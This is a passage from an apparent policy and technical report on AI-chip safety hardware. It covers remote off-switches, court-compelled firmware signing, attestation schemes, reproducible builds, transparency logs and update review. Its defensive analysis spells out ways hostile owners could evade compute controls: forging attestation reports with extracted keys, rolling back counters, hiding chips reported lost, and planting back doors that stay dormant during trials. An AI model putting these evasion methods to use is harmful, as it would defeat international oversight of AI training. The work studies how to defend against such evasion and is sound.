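A ratchet would also suit only a device that started out very strict. Aarne and Petrie consider it more reasonable in many cases to start with fairly permissive rules and tighten them if evidence of danger grows, which a ratchet rules out.

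### The hidden off-switch

Many people object to any remote power over a chip, whoever holds it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the summons came about two weeks after the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume.

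Nvidia denied having any such ability. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that nobody should build a remote off-switch into a chip. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres, and an off-switch would give hackers a single point from which to attack them all. The company compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

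Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. The scheme damaged trust and soon failed, which supports some of Nvidia's case. But the best-known technical flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users escape the government's access rather than letting outsiders listen in. For safety hardware, the example is as much a warning about owners who evade the rules as about hackers who take over the switch.

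Nvidia repeated its denial in December 2025, when it announced the tool that became Fleet Intelligence. Fudzilla quotes the company as saying that the software only reads information and that "there is no kill switch" in its GPUs. Nvidia also planned to publish the source code so that outsiders could examine it. In its August statement, however, it had defended software features as optional and under the user's control. Since November 2026, Nvidia has required neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool.

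A tool that only reports cannot turn off a chip, so these statements may all be true, but they apply only to the current firmware. Petrie's design for offline licensing would add an off-switch to existing chips through an ordinary firmware update signed by the manufacturer. The owner would still have to install that update, but a customer in China has reason to ask what future updates might contain.

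#### Replies to the objection

Supporters of flexHEG reply that sharing control removes the single point of failure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of those states would have to agree to disable it. A low threshold for granting permission protects owners, as does a high threshold for imposing new rules. But a single lenient state could keep supplying licences to an owner who had broken the rules.

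Shared control is less reassuring to an owner whose government has no vote, because that owner has to hope that the approvers disagree with one another.

Another reply is to make the design open so that experts from any country can search it for hidden switches. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an expert could miss a subtle weakness, and they mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They would prefer rivals to design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. That would prevent either side from secretly loosening the rules, but either side could also shut down the device by making its own processor give a different result.

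Publishing every update before installation would give owners time to see it and object. A device could refuse any update missing from a public record, so that nobody could secretly send special firmware to one customer. Publication can't stop approvers from openly adopting an abusive rule, but it would make that harder to deny.

These replies address the fear of a hidden off-switch better than the fear of having any off-switch at all. Any device that stops when its permission expires has an off-switch by design, and the owner must decide whether to trust the people who control it. Aarne and Petrie would add legal protections, such as laws that restrict the system to genuine threats to international security, and they would keep enforcement out of personal devices. They also argue that governments convinced of AI's dangers will control chips anyway, probably with less privacy and less shared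 control.

Devices that only report avoid most of this problem. According to Aarne and Petrie, users would always know which claims they were verifying and could refuse an illegal request. This holds only while the firmware does what it is described as doing, so owners would still want a say over updates that could add secret reporting.

### Approvers under court order

An approver may also sign an update because a court orders it to. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's stand with Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, the best-known case of a government trying to compel a company to sign firmware.

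After an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI wanted to read one attacker's locked iPhone. The phone limited how quickly anyone could guess its passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. An iPhone runs only software with Apple's signature, so the FBI could not remove these protections itself. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help by supplying software that would work only on that phone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

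Apple refused. It argued that Congress had never given courts this power, that the order would force it to write code against its will, and that the authorities would soon want the same software for other phones. Later that month, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. In late March, the government dropped the San Bernardino case because it had got into the phone with outside help. The dispute shows that a government may try to compel a signature, but no appeals court ruled on whether American law allows it.

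If the manufacturer alone signed updates for the example device, a single court order could force it to sign an update that stopped the device from counting operations. As in Apple's case, the order could limit the update to particular devices, such as those in a government's own data centres, so nobody else would notice a change.

With five-of-seven approval, the government would need legal power over five approvers to force a change. Where the approvers are based therefore matters more than the number of keys. If five were companies based in the United States, a single American court might be able to compel them all to sign. Courts could also block a repair by ordering just three approvers not to sign.

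If no country had power over more than two of the seven approvers, no single government could force or block an update. Two governments working together could have power over four approvers, enough to block an update but not to force one. Three could have power over six, enough to do either. Multinational companies complicate this count, because several countries may have power over the same company.

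The device can also limit what a compelled update achieves. IBM's coprocessor could erase an application's secrets if someone replaced the software beneath it without the required consent. A phone with the same protection would have erased the key to its data before running the FBI's version. On the example device, this would stop a government from using a compelled update to copy an owner's models, but it would not stop the update from switching off the operation count.

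## How can outsiders tell which version is running?

Suppose a government compels five of the seven approvers to sign firmware that doesn't count operations, then installs it in its own data centres. The signatures are valid, so the devices accept it. Attestation should let other governments discover the change by checking which firmware each device is running, without opening the device or trusting its owner.

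### From measurement to verdict

The device begins by measuring its code. At start-up, each stage of the firmware hashes the next stage before running it and records the result where later code can't alter it. AMD's SEV-SNP, the feature that encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine, measures that machine in a similar way. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains that the processor's firmware takes the machine's memory one page at a time and calculates, in slightly simplified form,

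new digest = Hash(old digest, page, information about the page).

The final digest therefore covers every page. The example device would also have to measure its ruleset and parameters. Otherwise, it could correctly report that it is running version 13's program while applying a limit of 10^27 operations.

Next, an auditor sends the device a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The device uses its private key to sign the challenge and the measurement together. The owner can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number. SEV-SNP reports have a 64-byte field for such data. The example device could fill a similar field with a hash of the challenge and the device's current operation count, so that one signature covers both.

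The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that particular chip, so the owner can't forward the challenge to a compliant device elsewhere and return that device's answer. The auditor then compares the measurement with a published list of accepted versions. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a central service that does this for data centres with thousands of servers. To retire an old version, an administrator removes it from the list.

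A device must sign its response to each new challenge, but it need not take a new measurement. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, gives the example of a start-up program whose measurement normally changes only when someone updates it. If an attacker took over version 13 a week after start-up, the device could still report the hash of the genuine version 13. Restarting the device before each attestation would help only until the attacker exploited the same flaw again.

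### An exact program or a trusted signer

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate a small program from the rest of a server, give each protected program two identities, a hash of the program as the processor loaded it and a hash of the signer's public key. A remote party can choose to accept only one exact program or any program from a given signer.

An auditor who checks the exact hash knows which code is running, but every update changes the hash. If the owner installs version 13 before its hash is on the list of accepted hashes, all 12,900 accelerators in the example data centre will appear to be breaking the rules. While the update spreads, the list has to include the hashes of both version 12 and version 13.

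Checking the signer avoids this work, but the auditor then has to trust everything the signer has released or will release. SGX also reports a security version number, so the auditor can exclude old releases by setting a minimum, but this can't exclude a bad release that someone signs later.

| Situation | Auditor checks the exact program | Auditor checks the signer and a minimum version |
|---|---|---|
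| The approvers release version 13 | Fails until the auditor adds its hash | Passes |
| Someone finds a flaw in version 12 | Fails once the auditor removes its hash | Fails once the auditor raises the minimum |
| The approvers sign special firmware for one site | Fails, because its hash isn't on the list | Passes |

Safety hardware can use both checks, with the device checking the approvers' signatures before installing an update and auditors checking the exact hash afterwards. If the approvers were compelled to sign the special firmware, the device would install it, but its hash would fail the auditors' check.

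AMD's reports also support both kinds of check. According to Powell, they contain the virtual machine's digest and a hash of its owner's public key. The owner can also sign a statement of the expected digest, and the firmware will refuse to launch a machine whose digest doesn't match.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

A signed report is weak evidence of which version a device is running if the owner has a copy of the signing key. If the owner extracts that key through a flaw in version 12, installing version 13 fixes the flaw, but the owner can still use the stolen key to sign reports for a device no matter what it is running.

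AMD's first server processors with encrypted virtual machines had this weakness. The same key signed reports for every firmware version, and the firmware supplied its own version number. Shen and Qin explain that an attacker could return to flawed firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any version. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) concluded that software alone probably couldn't fix the problem on those processors, and proposed a design that could restore trust after a firmware flaw.

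The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, gives each version its own secret. The chip has a permanent secret S, which only its start-up code can read. That code can calculate

C = HMAC(S, hash of the firmware),

where HMAC is a way of hashing data together with a secret key. The start-up code then blocks access to S until the next restart and passes C to the firmware, which derives its signing key from it. Version 12 and version 13 get different values of C. An owner who steals the first can't calculate the second without S, so the repaired device has a signing key that the owner has never seen.

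When firmware has several layers, each layer combines its own secret with the hash of the next layer to produce the next layer's secret. A change in one layer therefore changes that layer's key and every key above it. A layer that hasn't changed can certify the new key of the layer above, but if the lowest rewritable layer changes, the manufacturer may have to certify the device again. Caliptra, the open-source security block, uses this scheme, which is called DICE.

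Strict DICE keys create a problem for stored data, because version 13 can't read anything that version 12 encrypted with a key derived from its own secret. AMD's newer processors solve this with a chain of hashes, which Shen and Qin liken to DICE. For each layer of firmware, the chip assigns a starting secret to version 255 and hashes it once for every version below that. The secrets for versions 12 and 13 are therefore related by

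K12 = Hash(K13).

Firmware version 13 receives K13 and can calculate K12 from it with a single hash, but version 12 can't calculate K13 from K12. *AMD SEV PKI*, a guide from the software company enclaive, notes that this lets secrets move from an old version to the current one. SGX applies a similar rule to keys that depend on the signer.

IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes how AMD supplies a certificate for each combination of chip and version. An auditor can compare the version in the certificate with the version in the report. To issue these certificates on request, AMD probably has to keep each chip's secret or something derived from it. Rival states relying on such a service would have to trust AMD not to forge reports.

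### When a key outlives the code it certified

In AMD's chain, version 13 can calculate the keys of version 12, so a valid signature made with version 12's key could come from version 12 or any later version. IBM's engineers had considered this problem in the 1990s, when they designed outbound authentication, a way for programs on their secure coprocessor to prove their identity to outsiders.

Each card had to carry its own certificates once it left the factory. Smith (2004), in *Outbound authentication for programmable secure coprocessors*, explains why one permanent key would not have been enough. In its example, an auditor who distrusted version 12 couldn't tell a device running version 13 from one on which a corrupt version 12 was signing false reports. An auditor who trusted version 12 but not version 13 couldn't be sure a device was really running version 12, because once a signed copy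 of version 13 existed, the device might secretly have installed it.

The mistake is harder to see when one program certifies another's key. The operating system on IBM's card certifies keys for the application running on it. Suppose version 1 of the operating system certifies an application, and version 2 then replaces version 1 but keeps the same certifying key. The application's certificates name only version 1, although version 2 can now misuse the application's keys. An auditor who trusts version 1 but not version 2 will wrongly accept the certificates.

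Smith proved that no scheme of this kind can avoid the problem unless the certificates change too. A scheme is sound if auditors accept a key only when they trust every program that could misuse it, and complete if they accept the key whenever they trust all those programs. Suppose a device could present identical certificates after two different histories, and a program X could misuse the key in only one of them. An auditor might distrust X but trust every program that could misuse the key in the other history. Because the certificates are identical, this auditor must either accept the key in both cases, which makes the scheme unsound, or reject it in both, which makes the scheme incomplete.

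IBM tied the operating system's certifying key to the exact set of software that the application depended on. Any change to that software destroyed the key, and Miniboot 1, the layer that installs updates, created a new one with a certificate naming the current versions. When Miniboot 1 replaced itself, it created a key for its successor, signed a certificate naming both versions and destroyed its own private key in one indivisible step. A single malicious version could not remove itself from this record, because its predecessor had already signed a certificate naming it.

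An auditor who distrusts one version in the record also has to distrust every later one, because a corrupt Miniboot 1 could sign a certificate for its successor without installing it. DICE recovers better from corrupt firmware because the permanent start-up code calculates the new secret and the old firmware never handles it. IBM's read-only code couldn't certify a new key itself because it had no public-key cryptography.

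### Can version 13 rely on version 12's count?

Application developers wanted IBM's card to retain their secrets through updates. They also wanted to be able to check whether a version they later decided was untrustworthy, even one of their own, had ever had access to those secrets. Smith calls this a "right of retroactive paranoia". The card supports it by recording two kinds of period. An epoch lasts as long as a layer keeps its stored data. A configuration lasts only until the code in that layer or beneath it changes, so one epoch can contain many configurations.

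Auditors of the example device would need the same right. Suppose version 12 has counted 3 × 10^25 operations over the first 60 days of a training run at the data centre, and the owner then installs version 13.

Version 13 has to be able to read that count, because if it started from zero, the owner could perform an extra 3 × 10^25 operations. With a chain of keys like AMD's, version 13 can read the old count, but version 12 can't read the new one or convincingly alter it. Encryption alone doesn't stop the owner from restoring a copy of the count saved on day 20, so the device also needs storage that the owner can't roll back to an earlier state.

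A signature from version 13 shows only that version 13 found version 12's count in storage, not that the count is correct. The log should therefore record each version's count separately, labeled with the version number. If someone later finds a flaw in version 12, the auditor can work out how large the error in that version's count might be.

| What the auditor learns about version 12 | Highest possible true count | Left under the 10^26 limit |
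|---|---|---|
| It has no known flaw | 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| It counted low-precision operations at half their value | 6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| It let the owner rewrite the count | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

The last estimate does not use the device's log. It is the most that 12,900 accelerators could do in 60 days at 10^15 operations a second, assuming no others took part. If it were used, an honest owner would lose more than half of the remaining allowance because of a flaw that nobody had exploited. Other evidence might narrow the range, such as a site's energy consumption, which Ansari describes converting into an approximate number of operations.

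Sending the count to auditors every day would also limit the damage. If an auditor had a signed count from day 40, an owner who took control of version 12 on day 50 could not change that count. The device should also destroy version 12's signing key during the update, as IBM's card would, so that nobody can add entries to the old log afterwards. It therefore needs storage keys that later versions can calculate and signing keys that they can't. Smith regretted that IBM's card had no secure clock. The example device would need one to prove when each entry was made.

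### Proving that a repair is in place

After EntrySign, the flaw that let a server's administrator load forged microcode, AMD's customers needed to distinguish a repaired server from one whose administrator only claimed to have repaired it.

On some processors, showing outsiders which version is running took a second update, to the firmware that produces SEV-SNP reports. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), this update doesn't repair the microcode check but supports attestation on servers that have the repair. AMD published the minimum version of this firmware that customers should accept in a report, which was 24 for its Milan processors and 23 for the newer Genoa. Customers probably check this number instead of the microcode's because forged microcode might report a false version number.

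The signature is evidence for the reported version number because the signing key depends on the version numbers of all the trusted firmware, as AMD explains in a white paper on SEV-SNP.

Bachmeyer (2025) asked on a public mailing list how a virtual machine's own check could be reliable if an attacker controlled the microcode beneath it. The attacker might be able to make every check appear to succeed. The safest solution is to run the check on another computer. In the procedure Powell describes, the customer sends secrets to the virtual machine only after examining and accepting the report.

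A single version number can mislead if an update is still on trial, so SEV-SNP reports give four. If the example device used the same system during a trial of version 13, its report might look like this:

| Version in the report | Value during the trial | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 13 | The firmware running now |
| Committed | 12 | The oldest firmware the device can return to |
| Reported | 12 | The version whose key signs the report |
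| Launch | 12 | The firmware running when the protected workload started |

Powell treats the current version as informational and recommends checking the committed version for known flaws, because a device trying out version 13 could revert to version 12 the next day. The launch version matters for long training runs, since a run that started on flawed firmware may have leaked its secrets before the firmware was fixed.

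Even the right version number may not show that a repair has taken effect on a particular machine. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) lists both a minimum firmware version and a "mitigation bit" for the repair of one flaw in Milan processors. Linux kernel documentation (2026) describes two lists of such bits, one for repairs the firmware supports and one for repairs it has verified. An administrator can ask the firmware to verify a repair and add it to the second list. The result is useful to outsiders only if it also appears in a signed report, because the administrator controls what Linux displays.

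All of these checks fail if an attacker obtains the secret from which the chip derives its keys. Because Shen and Qin recovered that secret on Milan processors, a report alone can no longer prove that a Milan server has been repaired.

### Opened devices and missing devices

Some AI chips can already produce attestations. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 signs reports with factory-installed keys, and a protected environment on the server's main processor checks the reports. Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, this protection did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, so it could not attest a whole frontier training run.

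Relying on the main processor also exposes the GPU's attestation to that processor's weaknesses. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors and forge signed reports. Both companies replied that they had not designed these features to withstand such attacks.

That boundary is a serious problem for safety hardware because the owner keeps the device in their own building. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is supposed to solve this problem. Without a working enclosure, a valid signature would be only part of the evidence, and auditors would also need inspectors to check the hardware.

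Attestation also can't make a device respond. SEV-SNP has the same limit, and Powell notes that its customers have to trust the cloud provider to keep their virtual machines running. A device that stops responding might be broken, or its owner might have reported it lost and moved it to a secret data centre. About 3,200 of the example accelerators could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and 3,200 is less than 0.02% of that, so even a small rate of reported losses could hide a large training run.

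The 90-day lifetime doesn't solve this on the example device, because the approvers' renewal works on every device. An owner could copy the renewal file to the secret site and keep the missing accelerators running. Licences for individual chips would prevent this if the issuer demanded a new attestation before each renewal and refused to license any chip that its owner had reported lost.

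## How are changes reviewed and recorded before release?

An auditor who finds version 13's hash on the list of accepted versions knows only that somebody added it. The auditor has more reason to trust the version if competent people have read the source code, worked out what the change does, and confirmed that the signed file came from that code. Configuration control is the practice of identifying, reviewing, approving and recording every version and every change. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and shop scales all do this in some form, usually because regulators require it.

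### The record of one change

Configuration control starts from a baseline, a named version with every part on record. Anyone who wants to change it files a change request that describes the change and the reason for it. Engineers then write an impact analysis of what else the change would affect. Reviewers who did not write the change examine it, and the approvers decide whether to sign. After the release, an inventory records which devices run which version.

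Suppose version 13 of the example firmware counts each operation in a new 4-bit number format as half an operation. The record for the correction might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for version 14 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Version 13, with hashes of its source code, compiler, ruleset, parameters and finished firmware |
| Change request | Count each 4-bit operation as one operation instead of half |
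| Reason | Developers who train in 4-bit numbers can do up to twice the permitted work |
| Impact analysis | Only the counting code changes; runs that use 4-bit numbers will reach the limit sooner |
| Independent review | Two outside teams read the changed code, repeated the tests and built an identical file |
| Approval | A, B, C, E and F signed; D objected to the treatment of current runs; G did not reply |
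| Release | Public log entry on 1 March; trial on 129 devices from 3 March; all others from 10 March |
| Inventory on 1 April | 12,610 devices on version 14, 270 on version 13, 20 not answering |

D's objection shows why the impact analysis matters. Suppose a current training run has a recorded count of 6 × 10^25 operations, including 2 × 10^25 from 4-bit work, but the true count is 8 × 10^25. Version 14 can correct the old figure, which leaves the owner 2 × 10^25 operations instead of the expected 4 × 10^25, or it can let the error stand until the run ends. Someone therefore has to make a decision about the rules, even though the request describes a bug fix.

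Carmakers have to keep a similar record. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which governs software updates to road vehicles, lists nine items to record for each update. These include the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any requirement for an approved system, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

If an inventory also lists the components in each version, the approvers can look up which devices contain a shared software library when someone finds a flaw in it. Tacchella and colleagues note that a US executive order of 2021 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act required these component lists for software updates.

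### From source code to signed file

Reviewers read source code, but the device runs the binary file that a compiler makes from it. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. The attackers had inserted a back door during compilation, so a reviewer reading the company's source code would not have found it. SolarWinds signed the compromised software and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers.

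A reproducible build lets approvers detect this kind of substitution. Ordinary builds of the same source often produce different files, because the compiler inserts the time or a folder name, or processes files in a different order. Developers can remove these variations so that the same source always produces the same binary. Each approver can then build version 14 on a separate computer and compare its hash with the one in the manifest. Bybit's signers had no independent way to check what they were signing.

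Matching hashes don't rule out a back door inserted by the compiler, because approvers who all used the same corrupted compiler would all reproduce it. One way to detect this is diverse double-compiling, which uses an unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source. The new copy then compiles that source again, and the result should match the suspect compiler exactly.

Reproducible builds also can't reveal a secret second version. To reveal one, the developers need a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. If the example device accepted only logged updates, approvers under a court order could not keep special firmware secret.

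In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) built a system for auditing software distributed through APT, a widely used Linux package manager. It can detect a back door aimed at particular users, and it identifies the maintainer responsible for each package. It also keeps the source code available and uses reproducible builds to tie each binary to its source. The system requires no extra work from maintainers.

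### CHAINIAC

Whoever runs a log could show one copy to the public and another to a victim. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by having a group of independent servers, called witnesses, check and sign every entry.

To release an update, a minimum number of developers must each check the source code and sign a hash that covers both the source and the binaries. The witnesses check these signatures against the project's policy. Some also compile the source and compare the result with the developers' binary. Nikitin and colleagues call this a verified build, meaning that several parties have reproduced the binary, which a reproducible build only makes possible. If these checks pass, the witnesses add the release to the log and sign it together. Users' computers accept only releases that have been logged and signed this way.

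With seven witnesses, five must sign. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so if no more than two witnesses are corrupt, at least one honest witness belongs to both groups. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so two such histories can't both get five signatures.

The log also helps devices that have missed many updates. Besides the hashes that point back to earlier entries, it contains signatures that point forward, some of which skip many entries. A device that spent three years in a warehouse could verify the latest release in a few jumps, without checking every list of keys it had missed. But witnesses must keep their old keys to sign these forward links, which gives thieves more time to steal them. Nikitin and colleagues suggest deleting keys after about a year, so no jump could span more than about a year.

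The researchers tested verified builds on 127 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. Most took less than three minutes to build, though the programming language Perl took 28. Adding a release to the log took each witness between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time, almost all of it for the build. The researchers estimated that a server costing $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. For users, checking the log added 16% to the data they downloaded when looking for updates. These figures come from a prototype, and the researchers measured build times on four machines and extrapolated to larger groups.

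The cost would be trivial for a safety device that gets a new version every few months. The failures are more worrying. Twenty of the 127 packages produced a different hash from the one Debian had published, including 8 of the 27 packages that every Debian system needs. The hash can't show whether a mismatch comes from a harmless timestamp or a back door, so the approvers would have to explain every mismatch before signing.

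Nikitin and colleagues expect that a state might coerce enough developers into signing a malicious release. They argue that the log could deter this by keeping a permanent public copy of the release, because attackers prefer secrecy. The log can't help reviewers notice a well-hidden flaw, but it preserves the evidence for anyone who looks later.

Google publishes a release log for the system images of its Pixel phones, and since 2024 Apple has kept one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends these requests only to a server that can attest that it is running software from the log. Apple has also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can examine it. Safety hardware could use the same combination of log and attestation, but Apple runs both the servers and the log, whereas rival states would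 want witnesses of their own.

### Which changes need fresh approval?

Regulators in several fields have had to decide when a change to an approved product invalidates its approval.

| Field | No fresh approval | Fresh approval | Delay or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring instruments | Software outside legal control | Any new version of software under legal control | Some updates put the instrument out of use until an inspection |
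| Cryptographic modules | No code changes | Every new version, with less testing for small changes | A repaired module has no valid certificate at first |
| Road vehicles | Updates that don't affect an approved characteristic | Updates that do | The manufacturer judges which updates these are |
| Medical devices with a change plan | Changes within the plan | Changes outside it | Tests chosen in advance may miss a later problem |

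#### Measuring instruments

Fuel pumps and shop scales are the closest parallel to AI safety hardware, because their owners may profit from a false reading. Regulating such instruments is called legal metrology, and the latest guidance from its intergovernmental body, OIML, is *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023). It separates "legally relevant" software, which affects or protects the measurement, from other software. The instrument's certificate must list every approved version of the legally relevant software.

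An approved version can reach instruments in two ways. A verified update requires someone to break a physical or electronic seal, and nobody should use the instrument for legal purposes until it passes a new inspection. A traced update installs automatically and needs no inspection afterwards, but it must not affect existing parameters, and the instrument must record it. If inspectors could check 100 of the example devices a day, a verified update would take 129 days to cover the data centre, longer than a version's 90-day lifetime, so routine updates would have to be traced.

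The record of a traced update includes the old and new versions, the time, the outcome and, if available, the source. In one of OIML's examples, the module that keeps this record never changes, so a new version can't alter the record of its own installation. Where the risk of fraud is high, OIML recommends that examiners inspect or test the code behind the update procedure instead of relying on documents and functional tests.

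Some of these rules would not work well with a hostile owner. National law may let the owner refuse a traced update. The instrument also has to record failed update attempts, and when its storage is full, it may either delete the oldest entry or refuse the update. An owner could fill the storage by submitting thousands of invalid files, which would either erase evidence or block the next repair. A safety device would have to limit the number of attempts and send its records to auditors before the storage filled up.

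#### Cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data in federal systems. An accredited laboratory tests one exact version of a module, and NIST validates that version. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (May 2025) requires a laboratory to examine even changes unrelated to security. A change that affects security can avoid a full validation if it alters less than 30% of the items in each of several categories, such as algorithms, services and self-tests. For example, altering two of ten services counts as 20%.

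That limit measures how many items change, without regard to their importance. On the example device, the signature check might be one service in ten, so an update that replaced it would count as a 10% change.

A full validation takes 18 to 30 months, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a security vendor's guide. In a talk for a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in NIST's queue in late September 2025 and seven validations issued in August and September. At that pace the queue would take more than five years to clear, though two months is a short sample.

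#### Road vehicles

Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, a carmaker can assign an identifier to the software relevant to each approval. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format* explains that RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether the approval documents would need to change, whether the old test results would still cover the vehicle, and whether any modified function would affect the approval.

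If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must have the approval extended or get a new one. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, added that national law must also allow the update on vehicles already registered. Other updates need no new approval. The authorities instead certify the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years.

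Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, after no participating country objected within six months, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Under the interpretation in a working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amendments require an identifier for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for the approved system.

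The example device could use separate identifiers for its counting code and its message-handling code. After a repair to the message-handling code, a treaty partner could see that the counting code had not changed. However, carmakers choose their own identifiers, and a dishonest firmware author could leave one unchanged after altering the code. A hash of each module would avoid this problem.

#### Medical devices

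In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In guidance on AI-enabled software finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

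Such a plan would suit the classifier that distinguishes AI training from other work. The approvers might agree in advance to accept any retrained classifier that detects at least 95% of the training runs in a test set. The test set would have to stay secret and change regularly, or an insider could build a classifier that passed the test but missed one company's runs. The standard must also stay fixed. If each version were allowed to miss one percentage point more than the last, ten updates could cut detection from 95% to 85%.

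### Repair first or review first?

Certification can reward a vendor for ignoring a flaw, because a validated module keeps its certificate if left alone, but a repaired version is unvalidated. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), a web page last updated on 4 December 2026, confirms that a repaired version is not validated. NIST still "strongly" recommends installing repairs and then quickly validating the new version, but it leaves the decision to each organisation because it lacks both the information and the authority to make it.

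Vendors had asked for a faster procedure. *Revalidation in response to CVE* (Deboyser, 2017) describes a working group that formed after a 2016 conference presentation on combining security repairs with certification. The 2025 manual has a special route for published vulnerabilities. The laboratory confirms that every security-relevant change contributes to the repair and runs a fixed set of tests. The vendor doesn't have to meet most of the guidance issued since the original submission. Once the repaired version is validated, the old one normally loses its validation, so certification no longer gives vendors a reason to leave vulnerabilities unrepaired.

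NIST's approach of repairing first and validating later works because the vendor and the user usually both want a secure module. With safety hardware, the supposed repair may itself be an attack. Suppose the approvers have a repair on day 14 and a full review takes 45 days. Waiting for the review leaves the flaw open until day 59, while releasing the repair at once means unreviewed code runs for 45 days. In under 15 minutes, a malicious version could send out a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection, and a later review could not undo the leak.

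The approvers can reduce this risk by postponing only the slow parts of the review. Within a day or two, they could build the file independently, publish it in the log, read the changed lines and run the automated tests. AI agents can now repair some proofs within hours, so a computer-checked proof that the fix leaves the counting rules unchanged might also be ready in time. Reviewers could spend the following weeks looking for subtler problems.

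#### Keeping emergencies rare

Developers tend to use an emergency procedure for ordinary changes because it is quicker. A developer who has missed a deadline has a reason to describe a new feature as an urgent repair, or to include it in a real urgent repair. The FIPS requirement that a laboratory look for unrelated changes is a good defence against this.

The approvers could also give each emergency version a shorter lifetime than usual, such as 60 days, and renew it only after the full review. A 45-day review would leave 15 days to collect signatures, but if the review stalled, they would probably renew unreviewed code rather than let every accelerator stop. Publishing the number of emergency releases and renewals would at least show if this became a habit. If most releases were emergencies, that would mean the ordinary review was too slow.

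Lighter review may not even reduce delays much. NIST introduced interim validations as a temporary way to shorten its queue. They last two years instead of five, and NIST relies more on the laboratory's work and checks less itself. Lawlor reported that these measures had not significantly reduced waiting times.

#### Starting with a few devices

A staged release limits the damage from an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike adopted the practice after its faulty file crashed millions of computers. The example data centre might install version 14 on 129 of its 12,900 devices and wait a week before continuing. If a flaw made one device in a hundred fail, the trial would have a 73% chance of revealing it. If the flaw affected only one device in a thousand, the chance would fall to 12%. The approvers would need a trial on about 1,300 devices to restore the 73% chance.

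The trial devices should form a complete cluster, since devices that share a training run need compatible counting code. They should also cover every hardware model in use. The remaining devices keep the old flaw during the trial, so an urgent repair might be tested for hours instead of a week.

Trials are much weaker against a deliberate attack. A back door could stay inactive until a certain date or until it recognised a particular company's model. If the developer chose the trial devices, malicious code could also be written to behave well only on those devices. Choosing the devices at random after publishing the file would prevent this, but it would not prevent a delayed attack.

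### Rival reviewers and hostile owners

Most of the regulated examples depend on an authority that all parties accept. NIST can rely on accredited laboratories, but a state has little reason to accept a report from its rival's laboratory. Even among countries that apply the same vehicle regulations, several delegations at a UN meeting in September 2025 opposed automatic recognition of one another's certificates for update management, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Approvers in rival states would probably each insist on reading the source, building the file and testing the hardware themselves. They could do this in parallel, but the release would have to wait for the slowest of the five approvers needed for a signature.

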